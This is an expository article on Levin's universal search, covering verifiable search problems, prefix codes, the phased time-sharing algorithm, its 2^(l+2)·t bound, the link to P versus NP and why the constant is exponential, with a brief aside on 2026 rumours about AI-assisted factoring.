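# Levin's universal search and the cost of running all programs at once

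## Search problems, programs and time-sharing

Universal search is an algorithm that solves any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. It runs every possible program, giving each a little time on a fixed schedule, and stops when one prints an answer that passes the check. Leonid Levin, a mathematician then living in the Soviet Union, published it in 1973. Up to a constant factor, it is as fast as the best program for the problem, even if nobody has ever written that program. The factor is far too large for practical use. But the method of listing all programs and reserving a fixed share of a limited resource for each also appears in other parts of theory, including logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences by running a market in them.

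### Problems with checkable answers

Factoring 8051 means finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8051. Trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times before 83 divides it, giving 97. Anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. Adding two digits to the number makes the list of possible divisors about ten times as long, but adds only a few lines to the multiplication when done by hand.

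Problems with this asymmetry are called search problems. Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* defines one by a property A that relates two strings of bits. Given x, the task is to find a y for which A(x, y) is true. The length of y must be comparable to the length of x, and so must the time that some algorithm, called the verifier, needs to check A. Two quantities a and b are comparable if a ≤ (b + 2)^k and b ≤ (a + 2)^k for some fixed k. The answer must therefore be reasonably short and reasonably fast to check, but the definition doesn't limit how long it takes to find. In factoring, x is the number, y is the proposed pair of factors, and the verifier multiplies them. Other examples in *Hardness of Search Problems*, a page of Levin's recollections, are finding a short proof of a theorem and finding a short, fast program that generates a given string.

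Determining that a solution exists can be much easier than finding one. Cook (2022) illustrates this with factoring in *The P versus NP Problem*. A polynomial-time algorithm (one whose number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length) can determine whether a number has a proper divisor, but it need not find one, and nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm that does.

Factoring is believed to be hard because long efforts to find a fast method have failed. *Hardness of Search Problems* concedes that mathematicians have proved nothing to support this belief, and it was called into question in late 2026. The RSA keys that protect much internet traffic rely on 617-digit numbers, which known methods could not factor within the age of the universe, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026); in September of that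 year, an engineer at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to factor a 270-digit number. In late November, a rumour spread that Anthropic or OpenAI had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Neither had published one, as the Russian report *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) pointed out. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whose blog comment had started much of the talk, struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. Google did publish a paper, which it attributes to its AI system Cogentic. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes it as a claimed improvement on the best proven time bound, which dates from 1992. The new bound is still not polynomial, and at publication the files of the formal proof had not appeared.

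### Programs as strings of bits

Running every program requires a list of them. A computer stores each program as a finite string of zeros and ones, so the list can start with the one-bit strings, then the two-bit strings, and continue without end. Most strings are gibberish as programs, but they do no harm, since a machine that runs one either stops with a useless output or never stops.

A single universal machine can run every program on the list. It takes a program and an input and does to the input whatever the program prescribes, as every ordinary computer does. Levin's lecture notes, *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), give the slowdown for one simple design. If a special-purpose machine has a description c symbols long and needs T steps, the universal machine needs c²T steps. The slowdown factor, c², depends on the program but not on the input.

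Universal search gives short programs more of the machine's time than long ones. Giving each program of l bits the fraction 2^(-l) of the time does not work if every bit string counts as a program, because the fractions for each length add up to 1. The two strings of length 1 get a half each, which uses all the time, and the four strings of length 2 would need another quarter each.

The remedy is to admit only the strings of a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 is a prefix code. A reader can split the stream 110010111 into 110, 0, 10, 111 without any spaces, because it is clear where each word ends. The shares always fit for such codes, since the sum of 2^(-l) over all codewords is at most 1, a result called the Kraft inequality. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so there is no room for a fifth word. Adding 11 would raise the sum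 to 5/4, and the set would no longer be a prefix code because 11 is the beginning of both 110 and 111.

If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as bits, the chance that the record begins with a particular codeword of l bits is 2^(-l). No record can begin with two different codewords, since the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The argument also holds for an infinite code.

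Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a machine whose programs form a prefix code. The machine reads its program tape from left to right without backing up, and the program is exactly the part it has read when it halts. Nothing after that point can affect the run, so no halting program is the beginning of another. To convert an ordinary program, one can write its length with each binary digit doubled, then 01 as an end mark, then the program itself. This adds few bits, so a 1,000-bit program, whose length has ten binary digits, becomes 1,022 bits long.

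### Running programs side by side

A search cannot try every program by running each one until it stops, checking its output, and then starting the next. It would get stuck at the first program that loops forever, and even very short programs can do this.

There is also no general way to remove the programs that loop forever before the search starts. Alan Turing gave the argument in 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program halts when it receives its own text as input. Then one could write a program D that runs H on its input, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "does not halt". Given its own text, D halts exactly when H outputs "does not halt". H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist. A time limit does not help much either, because the only program that solves the problem may need more steps than the limit allows.

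One can always run a program for some number of steps, set it aside, and resume it later. Dovetailing is interleaving computations so that each gets unbounded time, even though some never halt.

Hutter starts from two algorithms, A and B, for the same problem. A may be fast on some inputs and hopeless on others, with B the reverse, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of input they have. A combined algorithm alternates between steps of A and steps of B and stops as soon as either has the answer. On every input, it takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two. If one needs 1,000 steps and the other would run forever, the combination finishes within 2,000. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* proposes the same method for depth-first and breadth-first search, two standard orders for exploring a tree of possibilities, and notes that the factor of 2 leaves out a little overhead for switching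 between them.

Running ten algorithms in rotation takes 10 times as long as running the fastest one alone. This doesn't work for an infinite list, because each program's equal share of the time would be zero. One solution is to add programs gradually. Round 1 runs one step of program 1, round 2 runs one step each of programs 1 and 2, round 3 runs one step each of programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Every program eventually gets as much time as it needs, but the total number of steps is large. Program i gets its t-th step in round t + i − 1, by which time the machine has done about (t + i)²/2 steps in all. If program 5 needs a million steps, the total is about 500 billion. The slowdown also grows with the length of the task, since doubling t roughly quadruples the total.

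Giving the programs fixed, unequal shares of the machine's time avoids the squaring. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every second step of what remains, program 3 every second step of what then remains, and so on, so the order of turns begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program i gets the fraction 2^(-i) of the machine's time, and the fractions add up to 1. It takes its t-th step before the machine has done 2^i · t steps in total, so it is slowed by a factor of at most 2^i however long it runs. For program 5 to run for a million steps, for example, the machine needs fewer than 32 million.

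Whether fixed shares are worth using depends on the program's position in the list. If the same million-step program is at position 100, the gradual schedule still needs only about 500 billion steps, while the fixed shares need more than 10^36. The fixed shares eventually need fewer steps as t grows, but at position 100 this happens only for values of t larger than any computer will ever run.

Position weighting gives the i-th program in the list a 2^(-i) share of the running time. Universal search instead uses length weighting, which gives a program of l bits a 2^(-l) share. If the programs form a prefix code, these shares sum to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality.

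When two trusted algorithms share time, the first output is the answer, but a list of all programs also includes programs for every wrong answer. Some print "Hello World", to take Hutter's example, and others print false factors almost immediately. So each time a program halts, the verifier tests its output, and the search continues unless the output passes. Universal search therefore needs problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and its total running time must include the time spent checking.

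### What a constant factor leaves out

Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how their running times grow. They write f(n) = O(g(n)) when the ratio f(n)/g(n) stays below some fixed number for every input size n, ignoring the size of that number. This is reasonable because, as Levin observes in his lecture notes, one can rebuild a machine so that each memory cell holds what several cells held before, and the new machine does the same work in a fraction of the time. A factor of 5 may therefore be a fact about the hardware, unlike a change from n to n².

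Suppose one algorithm takes 1,000,000n steps and another takes n². They take the same number of steps at n = 1,000,000. At n = 1,000, the first needs a billion steps and the second a million, so the algorithm with the better growth rate is a thousand times slower. At n = 1,000,000,000, it is a thousand times faster. "Optimal up to a constant factor" is a guarantee about large enough inputs, without specifying how large they must be.

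A running time of c·n is shorter than one of n² only when n is greater than c. Levin puts the number of atoms in the universe below 2^306. If c is larger than that, no one could store an input with n greater than c, so the guarantee has no practical use.

Such constants occur in serious mathematics. Cook mentions theorems of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour that yield O(n³) algorithms for a wide class of graph problems, but with constants so huge that the algorithms are not feasible. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be infeasible without a large constant. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* describes a hypothetical factoring method that takes n^10 steps for a number of n bits. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, a machine doing 10^18 operations a second would need about 41 million years.

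Levin's theorem, that universal search is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term, is a guarantee of this sort. If any program on the list factors integers in polynomial time, universal search already does too, but the constant factor makes it too slow in practice to threaten bank encryption. The first questions are therefore how large the constant is and whether anyone can reduce it. The evidence is not encouraging. *The program is still there* (2026) proves, under stated conditions, that any search guided only by how well candidate programs reproduce a sequence needs, in the worst case, an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence.

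The other question is what happens to the constant when the programs on the list are traders in a market. In logical induction, each trader is a rule for buying and selling mathematical sentences every day. The market must set prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit without limit. A search for factors ends with the first correct answer, but the market must run forever and withstand all the traders together. Listing them can therefore increase both the work of computing one day's prices and the number of days before the prices are good.

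## Levin's universal search, step by step

Levin's 1973 note fills two pages of a Russian journal and contains two theorems. In Theorem 2, which is about universal search, Levin states in one sentence that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term comparable to the length of the input x. The note does not describe the algorithm.

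### The two theorems of 1973

Theorem 1, which made the note famous, states that six search problems are what Levin calls universal, meaning that every search problem reduces to each of them. The six include covering a set with a limited number of given subsets, fitting one graph into another, and filling a grid with numbers when only certain numbers may be neighbours. To reduce one problem to another, fast algorithms translate any instance of the first into an instance of the second, and translate solutions in both directions. So if no algorithm solves some search problem in less than f(n) time, no algorithm solves any of these six in less than f(n) time either. Computer scientists now call such problems NP-complete. Stephen Cook and Richard Karp discovered them independently of Levin in work from 1971 and 1972.

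Theorem 1 assumes that some search problem is hard, which Levin could not prove. Theorem 2 provides an algorithm whether search problems are hard or easy.

Levin recalls how he came to both in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, an article based on a 2021 talk. His teacher Andrei Kolmogorov had used a universal machine to define the amount of information in a string. Levin noticed that a similar construction gave an optimal algorithm for a problem now called Tiling. In the version in Levin's lecture notes, a tile is a square with a letter at each corner, and two tiles may touch if the letters on the shared side match. The task is to complete a large square from its first row, using only certain tiles. Each row can encode the memory of a computer at one moment, and the matching rule forces every row to follow correctly from the one above. A completed square is then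 a record of a verifier checking an answer and accepting it. Every search problem therefore reduces to Tiling, so an optimal algorithm for Tiling yields one for all of them.

Kolmogorov found optimality up to a constant too abstract. He was much more interested in the remark that everything reduces to Tiling, and thought Levin should publish that instead. Levin held back because he wanted to show the same for problems mathematicians already cared about, and he spent years trying to do so for graph isomorphism and small circuits. Then he got into trouble with the Communist authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything he had while he still could. Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search in his note, which the journal recorded as received on 7 June 1972.

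Few people noticed Theorem 2. Levin's note doesn't describe the algorithm, and the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot, who was working in Novosibirsk at the time, thought this was one reason the theorem got less attention than it deserved. He recounts in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984) that his colleagues there never learned what Levin's algorithm was, and that one of them, Sazonov, published his own in 1980. Richard Lipton points out in his blog post *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) that the note has "not a single proof", though he praises its many ideas.

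An English version of Levin's note circulates with proofs that Levin did not write. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Levin Translation* (2024) explains that he used the AI model Claude to translate the note and then, for fun, to fill in the proofs, which came with a warning that they were "educated guesses". The proof sketch for Theorem 2 does not establish the theorem, because its schedule gives program i a budget of 2^(i−t)·t steps in round t. These budgets shrink so quickly that program i gets at most 2i + 2 steps in total, however long the search runs, and a program that needs more never finishes.

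### The search in phases

The following version works. It takes an instance x and a verifier for A(x, y), and uses a prefix code whose codewords are easy to list, such as the one from the previous section that puts the program's length in front. Here l(p) is the length of program p in bits, and all logarithms are base 2.

1. Set T = 2.
2. Take each program p with l(p) ≤ log T, shortest first. Run it on x from the beginning for at most T·2^(-l(p)) steps. If it halts with an output y before then, use the steps that remain to run the verifier on x and y.
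3. If the verifier accepts, print y and stop the whole search.
4. If no program has succeeded, double T and return to step 2.

Each pass through step 2 is a phase. Programs longer than log T are not run in that phase because they would be allotted less than one step.

The small prefix code 0, 10, 110, 111 shows how the budgets grow. Here are the steps that each of its four programs gets in the first four phases:

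| Phase T | 0 | 10 | 110 | 111 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

A real programming language has infinitely many programs, and the search runs more of them as T grows. But their total running time in each phase never exceeds T, and a program that loops forever uses up only its own budget.

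This is a form of dovetailing that runs one program at a time. Each phase restarts the programs from the beginning, which wastes little work because budgets double from one phase to the next. A program that gets 1,024 steps in one phase got 512, 256, 128 and so on in the earlier ones, which add up to less than 1,024. Because programs restart, the machine never has to store thousands of half-finished computations.

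Levin describes the search as an ordering of answers. For an instance x and a possible answer y, he considers every program that produces y from x and adds its length in bits to the logarithm of its running time, including the time to check y. The smallest such sum is Kt(y|x), and the optimal search tries answers in order of increasing Kt. Apart from rounding, the phases follow the same order. A program of l bits that needs t steps has enough time in phase 2^k exactly when 2^(k−l) ≥ t, or equivalently l + log t ≤ k. Phase 2^k therefore finds every answer with Kt at most k.

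An ordinary brute-force search tries short answers before long ones, but ordering by Kt can put a much longer answer first. If a 30-bit program prints a million zeros in about a million steps, that string has a Kt of about 50, which is the program's 30 bits plus about 20 for the logarithm of its running time. A typical string of 100 random bits has no description much shorter than itself, so its Kt is about 100 or more, and the search takes roughly 2^50 times as long to reach it. Levin remarks that, similarly, a shorter proof of a theorem may be much harder to find than a longer one.

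### Why the total is below 2^(l+2)·t

If an l-bit program solves the instance x, and running it and verifying its answer takes t steps in total, then universal search stops after fewer than 2^(l+2)·t steps.

Phase T takes at most T steps. Its budgets add up to T times the sum of 2^(-l(p)) over the programs run in that phase, and by the Kraft inequality this sum is at most 1.

Second, the search stops by the first phase in which T is at least 2^l·t. The program's budget in that phase is T·2^(-l), which is at least t, so it has time to find its answer and have the verifier accept it. Since T doubles each phase, the first power of two that is large enough is less than 2^(l+1)·t.

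Third, the earlier phases together take less time than the last one, because 2 + 4 + 8 + … + T = 2T − 2. The total time is less than 2T, and so less than 2^(l+2)·t.

Another program may of course succeed earlier, which only makes the search shorter.

If l = 10 and t = 1,000, the program first runs in phase 2^10, where it gets one step. It gets 512 steps in phase 2^19 and 1,024 in phase 2^20, where it finishes. The budgets of all phases through 2^20 add up to 2^21 − 2 = 2,097,150, so the search takes fewer than 2.1 million steps to complete a task of 1,000. The general bound, 2^12 · 1,000 = 4,096,000, is almost twice as large here because it must also cover programs that need slightly more steps than a phase allows. A program that needed 1,025 steps, for example, would not finish until phase 2^21, and the total could approach 4.2 million.

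Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, credits essentially the same argument to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of induction by short programs. Chedid's bound, 2^(l+1)·t, is half as large because he sets t equal to the program's budget in the last phase, which is correct only if t is a power of two. In the 10-bit example his formula gives 2,048,000 steps, slightly less than the sum of the budgets.

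An ideal machine that ran all programs truly in parallel, each at its fixed fraction 2^(-l) of full speed, would need only 2^l·t steps. Hutter (2002) gives this bound for Levin's search in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. He also notes that replacing parallel runs with repeated runs with doubled time limits increases the number of steps by at most a factor of 4, which is the ratio of 2^(l+2) to 2^l.

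We can recover the wording of Theorem 2 by splitting t into the s steps the program runs and the v steps the verifier takes. The bound becomes 2^(l+2)·s + 2^(l+2)·v. The first term is the program's running time multiplied by a constant. In a search problem, v is at most (n + 2)^k for some fixed k, where n is the length of x. Since n + 2 is at least 2, the second term is at most (n + 2)^(k+l+2). Levin's definition of "comparable" allows any fixed exponent, so the second term counts as comparable to the length of x. For a 10-bit program, the exponent this argument gives is 12 higher than the verifier's. The theorem is therefore informative mainly when finding an answer takes much longer than checking one. If some program solves a problem in n steps and the verifier takes n³ steps, the second term dominates the bound.

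The proof doesn't require the same program to be best on every input. *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* (Levin, 2022) states that no algorithm can beat the search by more than a constant factor, even on a subset of the instances. Suppose that one program factors numbers of a special form quickly and fails on all others. Universal search is then also fast on the special numbers, up to a constant factor that depends on the program, without being told to look for them. The search is also never much slower than trying all candidate answers. For every string y of n bits, some program contains y and prints it. In the prefix code with the length in front, this program is about n + 2·log n bits long, plus a constant, so the search finds y within 2^n steps multiplied by a polynomial in n.

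### What the problem must provide

The first requirement is a fast verifier, because the search multiplies the time spent on the final check by 2^(l+2), the same factor it applies to the program's own running time.

Hutter's example of a problem that fails the requirement is multiplying two n × n matrices. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster known method takes a constant times n^2.81. Universal search could not benefit from a still faster program, such as one that needed only about n²·log n steps, even if that program were on the list. The search would have to check products many times, and Hutter knows of no way to check one in fewer than about n^2.81 steps. Problems of this kind need a different method, such as Hutter's own, which looks for proofs that a program is correct.

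The second requirement is that a solution exists. Suppose a universal search looks for two smaller numbers whose product is 8053. Because 8053 is prime, no output can satisfy the verifier, so the search runs phase after phase without halting. Trakhtenbrot points out that Theorem 2 claims optimality only for inputs that have a solution. He also mentions an open question, promoted by Juris Hartmanis, of whether any algorithm is optimal both for inputs that have a solution and for those that don't.

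One can easily make the search halt by running it alongside a brute-force search through all answers of the permitted length, and stopping with "no solution" when the brute-force search has tried them all. Chen and Flum's *On Optimal Inverters* uses this construction for any problem that comes with an algorithm for deciding whether a solution exists. On solvable inputs, this roughly doubles the running time. On unsolvable inputs, the combination is only as fast as the added algorithm, which takes exponential time if it is brute force.

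Even on solvable inputs, universal search is optimal only at finding a solution. A program that merely confirms that one exists can be much faster, as the example of factoring suggests. Chen and Flum prove a general result of this kind. They assume that some yes-or-no question outside P, the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, always has short, quickly checkable evidence for whichever answer is correct. From each instance of the question they build a logical formula that can be satisfied by evidence for either answer, so it is always satisfiable. A program that recognises the formula's form can accept it at once. But a satisfying assignment would contain the evidence and so answer the question, and by assumption no polynomial-time program can do that for every instance.

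### What the machine must provide

In the proof, each step of a program counts as one step of the search. In practice, the machine must also look up the program's next instruction, count its steps, stop it at its step limit, and restore the memory before the next program starts. If all this takes at most, say, 20 steps per program step, the bound grows by a factor of 20 and the theorem still holds. It fails if the number of steps per program step grows with the length of the run.

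Levin states Theorem 2 for Kolmogorov-Uspensky machines, which meet this condition. Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky designed them in the 1950s, when mathematicians thought Turing machines were too restricted to give meaningful results about the minimum time a task requires. A Turing machine keeps its data on a tape and moves along it one cell at a time. A Kolmogorov-Uspensky machine keeps its data in a network of nodes joined by two-way links of different colours. Each node has a limited number of links, and the machine can change the links near where it is working.

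Levin's lecture notes compare the two designs on the simple task of checking whether a string is the same word written twice. A Turing machine needs about n² steps for a string of n letters, because its head must move back and forth between the two halves. A machine with links needs only about n steps, because it can keep a direct connection to the place it has reached in each half. Links also help a machine that runs other programs, because it can keep a program's instructions linked to the place where the program is working. The number of steps needed to look up an instruction then depends on the program but not on how far the computation has spread. The machine can also record the changes a program makes and later undo them in about the time it took to make them.

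On Turing machines with several tapes, universal search is optimal only up to a constant times a logarithm. The machine running the search has a fixed number of tapes, while the programs on its list may use any number, and the standard way to simulate many tapes on two turns t steps into roughly t·log t. For a program that runs for a million steps, the logarithm is about 20, which is small compared with a factor such as 2^12, but it grows with t. Chen and Flum's own proof uses the gradual schedule, which adds one program per round, and on multitape machines it yields a bound proportional to the square of the best program's time.

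In every version of the theorem, the best program means the best program for the machine on which the search runs. Hutter therefore measures all running times on one universal machine, which also rules out speed-ups that come only from larger memory cells. Another kind of hardware might still run a particular algorithm faster than any program on the list. Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, argues that a sufficiently flexible computer could nearly close this gap by building a copy of the other machine and passing the input to it, with only a fixed overhead that does not grow with the computation. Dewey proves that such computers exist in an abstract setting and gives plausibility arguments for physical ones. He adds that no present-day computer is flexible enough, and that existing designs can differ in speed by as much as a polynomial.

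### If P equals NP

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions that ask whether an instance of a search problem has a solution. P = NP is the hypothesis that, for each such question, some program answers it in polynomial time on every instance. If this hypothesis is true, universal search already finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist. Chen and Flum credit this observation to Yuri Gurevich, though other writers sometimes attribute it to Levin.

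The standard example is satisfiability. A formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to find values that make it true. If P = NP, there is a polynomial-time program B that determines whether a formula is satisfiable. B need not produce the values, but a second program can find them by running B repeatedly, fixing one variable at a time.

Suppose the formula is (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c). With a set to true, B outputs "satisfiable" on what is left, so a stays true. With b also set to true, the formula requires both c and not c, so B outputs "unsatisfiable" and b must be false. Setting c to true then satisfies the formula. For n variables, this takes n runs of B on formulas no longer than the original. The procedure works even if B halts only on satisfiable formulas. One then runs B on both values of each variable in parallel and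 keeps the value that B accepts first.

This second program has some fixed length l and runs in polynomial time. It is on universal search's list, as every program is, and checking whether values satisfy a formula takes about as many steps as the formula is long. By the bound above, universal search finds satisfying values in at most 2^(l+2) times a polynomial number of steps, which is still polynomial because l is fixed. This holds even if nobody has found B or knows that P = NP.

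Conversely, suppose that universal search takes at most q(n) steps on every satisfiable formula of length n, where q is a polynomial. Then we can decide whether a formula of length n is satisfiable by running the search for q(n) steps and answering "no" if it has found nothing by then. This takes polynomial time, and satisfiability is NP-complete, so P = NP.

Using the second procedure requires knowing q. If a proof of P = NP gave neither a program nor a time bound, we would have an algorithm that finds satisfying values in polynomial time whenever they exist, but we would not know how long to wait before concluding that there are none.

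## How large the constant is, and why it is exponential

Even if P = NP, the polynomial bound on universal search contains the factor 2^(l+2), where l is the length in bits of the program that finds the answers. For a 100-bit program, 2^l alone is about 1.3·10^30. A machine doing a billion steps a second would take about 4·10^13 years to run that many steps, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe, even if the program itself needed only one step.

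A hundred bits is very little code. Schmidhuber, in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, describes an experimental search that uses a language of 68 instructions. If all of them are equally likely, naming one takes log 68, or about 6.1 bits, so 100 bits have room for 16 instructions. Here is how the time grows with the length of a program that needs a single step:

| Length in bits | 2^l | Time at a billion steps a second |
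|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1·10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1·10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1·10^15 | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2·10^18 | 37 years |
| 70 | 1.2·10^21 | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 1.3·10^30 | 4·10^13 years |

A machine a thousand times faster would reach programs about ten bits longer, which is less than two more instructions in Schmidhuber's language.

The bound 2^(l+2)·t is an upper limit, and a real search may finish sooner, for example because many programs halt before they use up their budgets. Hernández-Orallo (2018) concludes in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that the bound still can't be lowered in general, because on some universal machines the short programs do use their full budgets.

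### How the shares affect the factor

The factor is 2^l only because universal search weights programs by length. Schmidhuber's statement of Levin's method instead weights them by their position in a list of all binary strings, shortest first, which slows the i-th program by a factor of about 2^i. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, call this kind of schedule SIMPLE. Position weights are convenient in proofs, and the standard algorithm for logical induction uses them for its traders.

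They are much worse for long programs. There are 2^l − 2 non-empty strings shorter than l bits, so the l-bit strings start at position 2^l − 1, and the factor for an l-bit program is about 2^(2^l). For a ten-bit program, the factor is at least 2^1023, or about 9·10^307. Even for a nine-bit program, it exceeds Levin's limit of 2^306 for the number of atoms in the universe.

Li and Vitányi's improved version, SEARCH, runs in phases like the algorithm in the previous section and reduces the factor to about 2^l. Other weights give factors in between. The sum of 1/i² over all positions i is about 1.64, so a schedule can give the i-th program a share of 0.6/i². An l-bit program is near position 2^l, so its factor is about 2^(2l).

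| Share of the time | Factor for l bits | 10 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(-i) for the i-th program | about 2^(2^l) | about 10^308 | a number with 4·10^29 digits |
| near 1/i² for the i-th program | about 2^(2l) | about 10^6 | about 10^60 |
| 2^(-l) for an l-bit program | 2^l | 1,024 | about 10^30 |

No fixed division of running time can keep the slowdown below a factor of 2^l for every program of l bits. There are 2^l strings of that length and the shares add up to at most 1, so at least one string gets a share of 2^(-l) or less. Some can get larger shares, but fewer than one in a thousand can get more than a thousand times 2^(-l).

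Shares of 1/i would come closest to this limit, but their sum is infinite. *Frontier Search*, by Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, shows what happens if one uses 1/i anyway. Its algorithm assigns a cost to every possible next step and always executes the one with the lowest cost. If step τ of program i has cost i·τ, the total time to finish a program that needs τ steps is at most i·τ·log(i·τ). The slowdown is therefore about 2^l·(l + log τ), which isn't constant because it grows slowly with the running time.

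The same logarithm appears if universal search accepts every binary string as a program. Hernández-Orallo gives a total of (k − 1)·2^(k+1) + 2 steps without a prefix code and 2^(k+1) with one, where k is l + log t for the program that succeeds, taken as a whole number. The prefix code removes a factor of about k, but it also makes the programs longer. The code described earlier adds 22 bits to a 1,000-bit program, which multiplies the search time by about four million. If the program runs for 2^40 steps, k is 1,040 without the prefix code, so the search is about 4,000 times faster without it. Levin's theorem needs a prefix code to make the factor constant, but this code slows the search for any program of this length that a computer could finish running.

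Hutter points out that SEARCH is itself a program on SIMPLE's list. SIMPLE therefore runs SEARCH along with everything else and is at most a fixed factor slower than SEARCH. For programs longer than SEARCH's own code, SIMPLE's slowdown therefore also grows only like 2^l, not double exponentially. But the fixed factor is 2 to the power of SEARCH's position on the list. Even if SEARCH could be written in 100 bits, this factor would have about 4·10^29 digits, so Hutter recommends using SEARCH directly.

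### Trading length for running time

Universal search takes about 2^l·t = 2^(l + log t) steps to run an l-bit program that takes t steps by itself. The exponent is the sum that Levin minimises in Kt. If Kt is the smallest value for any answer the verifier accepts, the search takes about 2^Kt steps, and always fewer than 2^(Kt+2). Hernández-Orallo uses this to measure a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find and verify a solution.

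Kt weighs a program's length against its running time. As Sun and colleagues explain, a program that is m bits shorter may take 2^m times as long and still have the same Kt. For example, a 40-bit program that runs for 2^30 steps and a 60-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps both have a Kt of 70.

This trade-off between program length and running time often favours brute force. Suppose a 50-bit program finds n-bit answers by trying them all in 2^n steps, and a clever 300-bit program finds them in n² steps. Adding each program's length to the base-2 log of its running time gives 50 + n and 300 + 2·log n, which are equal when n is about 266. Below that size, universal search reaches the brute-force solution first. At that size, it needs about 2^316 steps, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Universal search is optimal up to a constant here, as Levin's theorem says, but it could never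 run long enough in practice to get an answer from the clever program.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, and so does the constant. Suppose an interpreter for language B, written in language A, is c bits long. Any B program of l bits can run in A as the interpreter followed by the program, which makes l + c bits. Moving from B to A therefore multiplies the constant by at most 2^c times the interpreter's slowdown. Neither depends on the input as long as the interpreter does a bounded amount of work per step, so the theorem holds in both languages. But an interpreter of only 100 bits could multiply the search time by about 10^30.

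One can also design a language to suit one program, P. In the new language, the single bit 0 stands for P, and 1 followed by any program of the old language stands for that program. This is still a prefix code. P is now one bit long, so universal search takes less than eight times as long as P, while every other program is one bit longer and has twice its old factor. The constant for a given program therefore depends on the language.

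But no language can make most programs short. A prefix code has at most 2^90 codewords of 90 bits or fewer, so among 2^100 different programs, at most one in 1,024 can be that short.

For languages people might use, the choice of instructions has a large effect. Suppose a common operation is missing from Schmidhuber's language and takes four instructions to write out. Each use then adds three instructions and makes the search 68³, or about 314,000, times longer. If the operation is added as a 69th instruction, a 16-instruction program that doesn't use it takes only about 26% longer to find. To test his system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, Schmidhuber similarly added three instructions for the puzzle and adjusted the starting probabilities so that the search would try them early.

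### Guessing a password

Universal search divides its time between programs. Could a method that works in some other way avoid the exponential factor?

Suppose there are 2^l verifiers, one for each string of l bits, and each accepts only its own string. Someone picks a verifier at random. A search method may run it on any candidate but can't look at its code. Every wrong candidate gets the same response, so a failed check shows only that that candidate is wrong. The method may as well fix the order of its guesses in advance. The accepted string is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so on average the method needs (2^l + 1)/2 checks, or about 2^(l−1). Choosing the order at random doesn't help, since the average is the same for every order. For l = 100, this is about 6·10^29 checks.

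Yet for each of these verifiers, a program only slightly longer than l bits contains the password and prints it in about l steps. On most of the 2^l verifiers, a method that works for all of them must therefore be slower than the best program by a factor exponential in l. Universal search is never much slower than trying every candidate, so it is close to the best possible method for this task.

Real verifiers, however, are not sealed. If a verifier compares the candidate with a stored password, a method that reads the verifier's code can copy the password out. Universal search can do this too if the instance x includes the verifier's code. Its programs receive x as input, and one of them reads passwords out of such code.

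When the verifier's code is available, whether the constant must be exponential depends on whether P = NP. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, lists three fundamental results of Levin's that involve running times exponential in the length of some program, and asks whether this dependence could be made polynomial. He notes that for universal search it can't be unless P = NP.

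Satisfiability shows why the constant is so large. For any satisfiable formula with n variables, a program that contains satisfying values and prints them is only slightly longer than n bits and takes about n steps. If universal search were slower than this program by only a factor polynomial in the program's length, it would find satisfying values in polynomial time for every satisfiable formula, and P would equal NP.

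This leaves room for a slowdown between polynomial and fully exponential, such as 2^√l. The exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, would rule this out by the same argument. It is the conjecture that satisfiability takes time exponential in n even when each clause has only three variables. The base could still be less than 2. The exponential factor is proven for methods that can only test candidates, but rests on widely believed conjectures for methods that can also read the problem.

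### When partly correct programs score points

In many searches, unlike a password check, a nearly correct guess earns partial credit. *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (Silva, 2026) studies how much this helps in finding a program that generates a given sequence. The search proposes candidate programs, and its only information is a score for each, such as the number of terms it reproduces. Silva's examples of such searches include Levin's search and evolutionary methods, which alter and recombine the best candidates so far.

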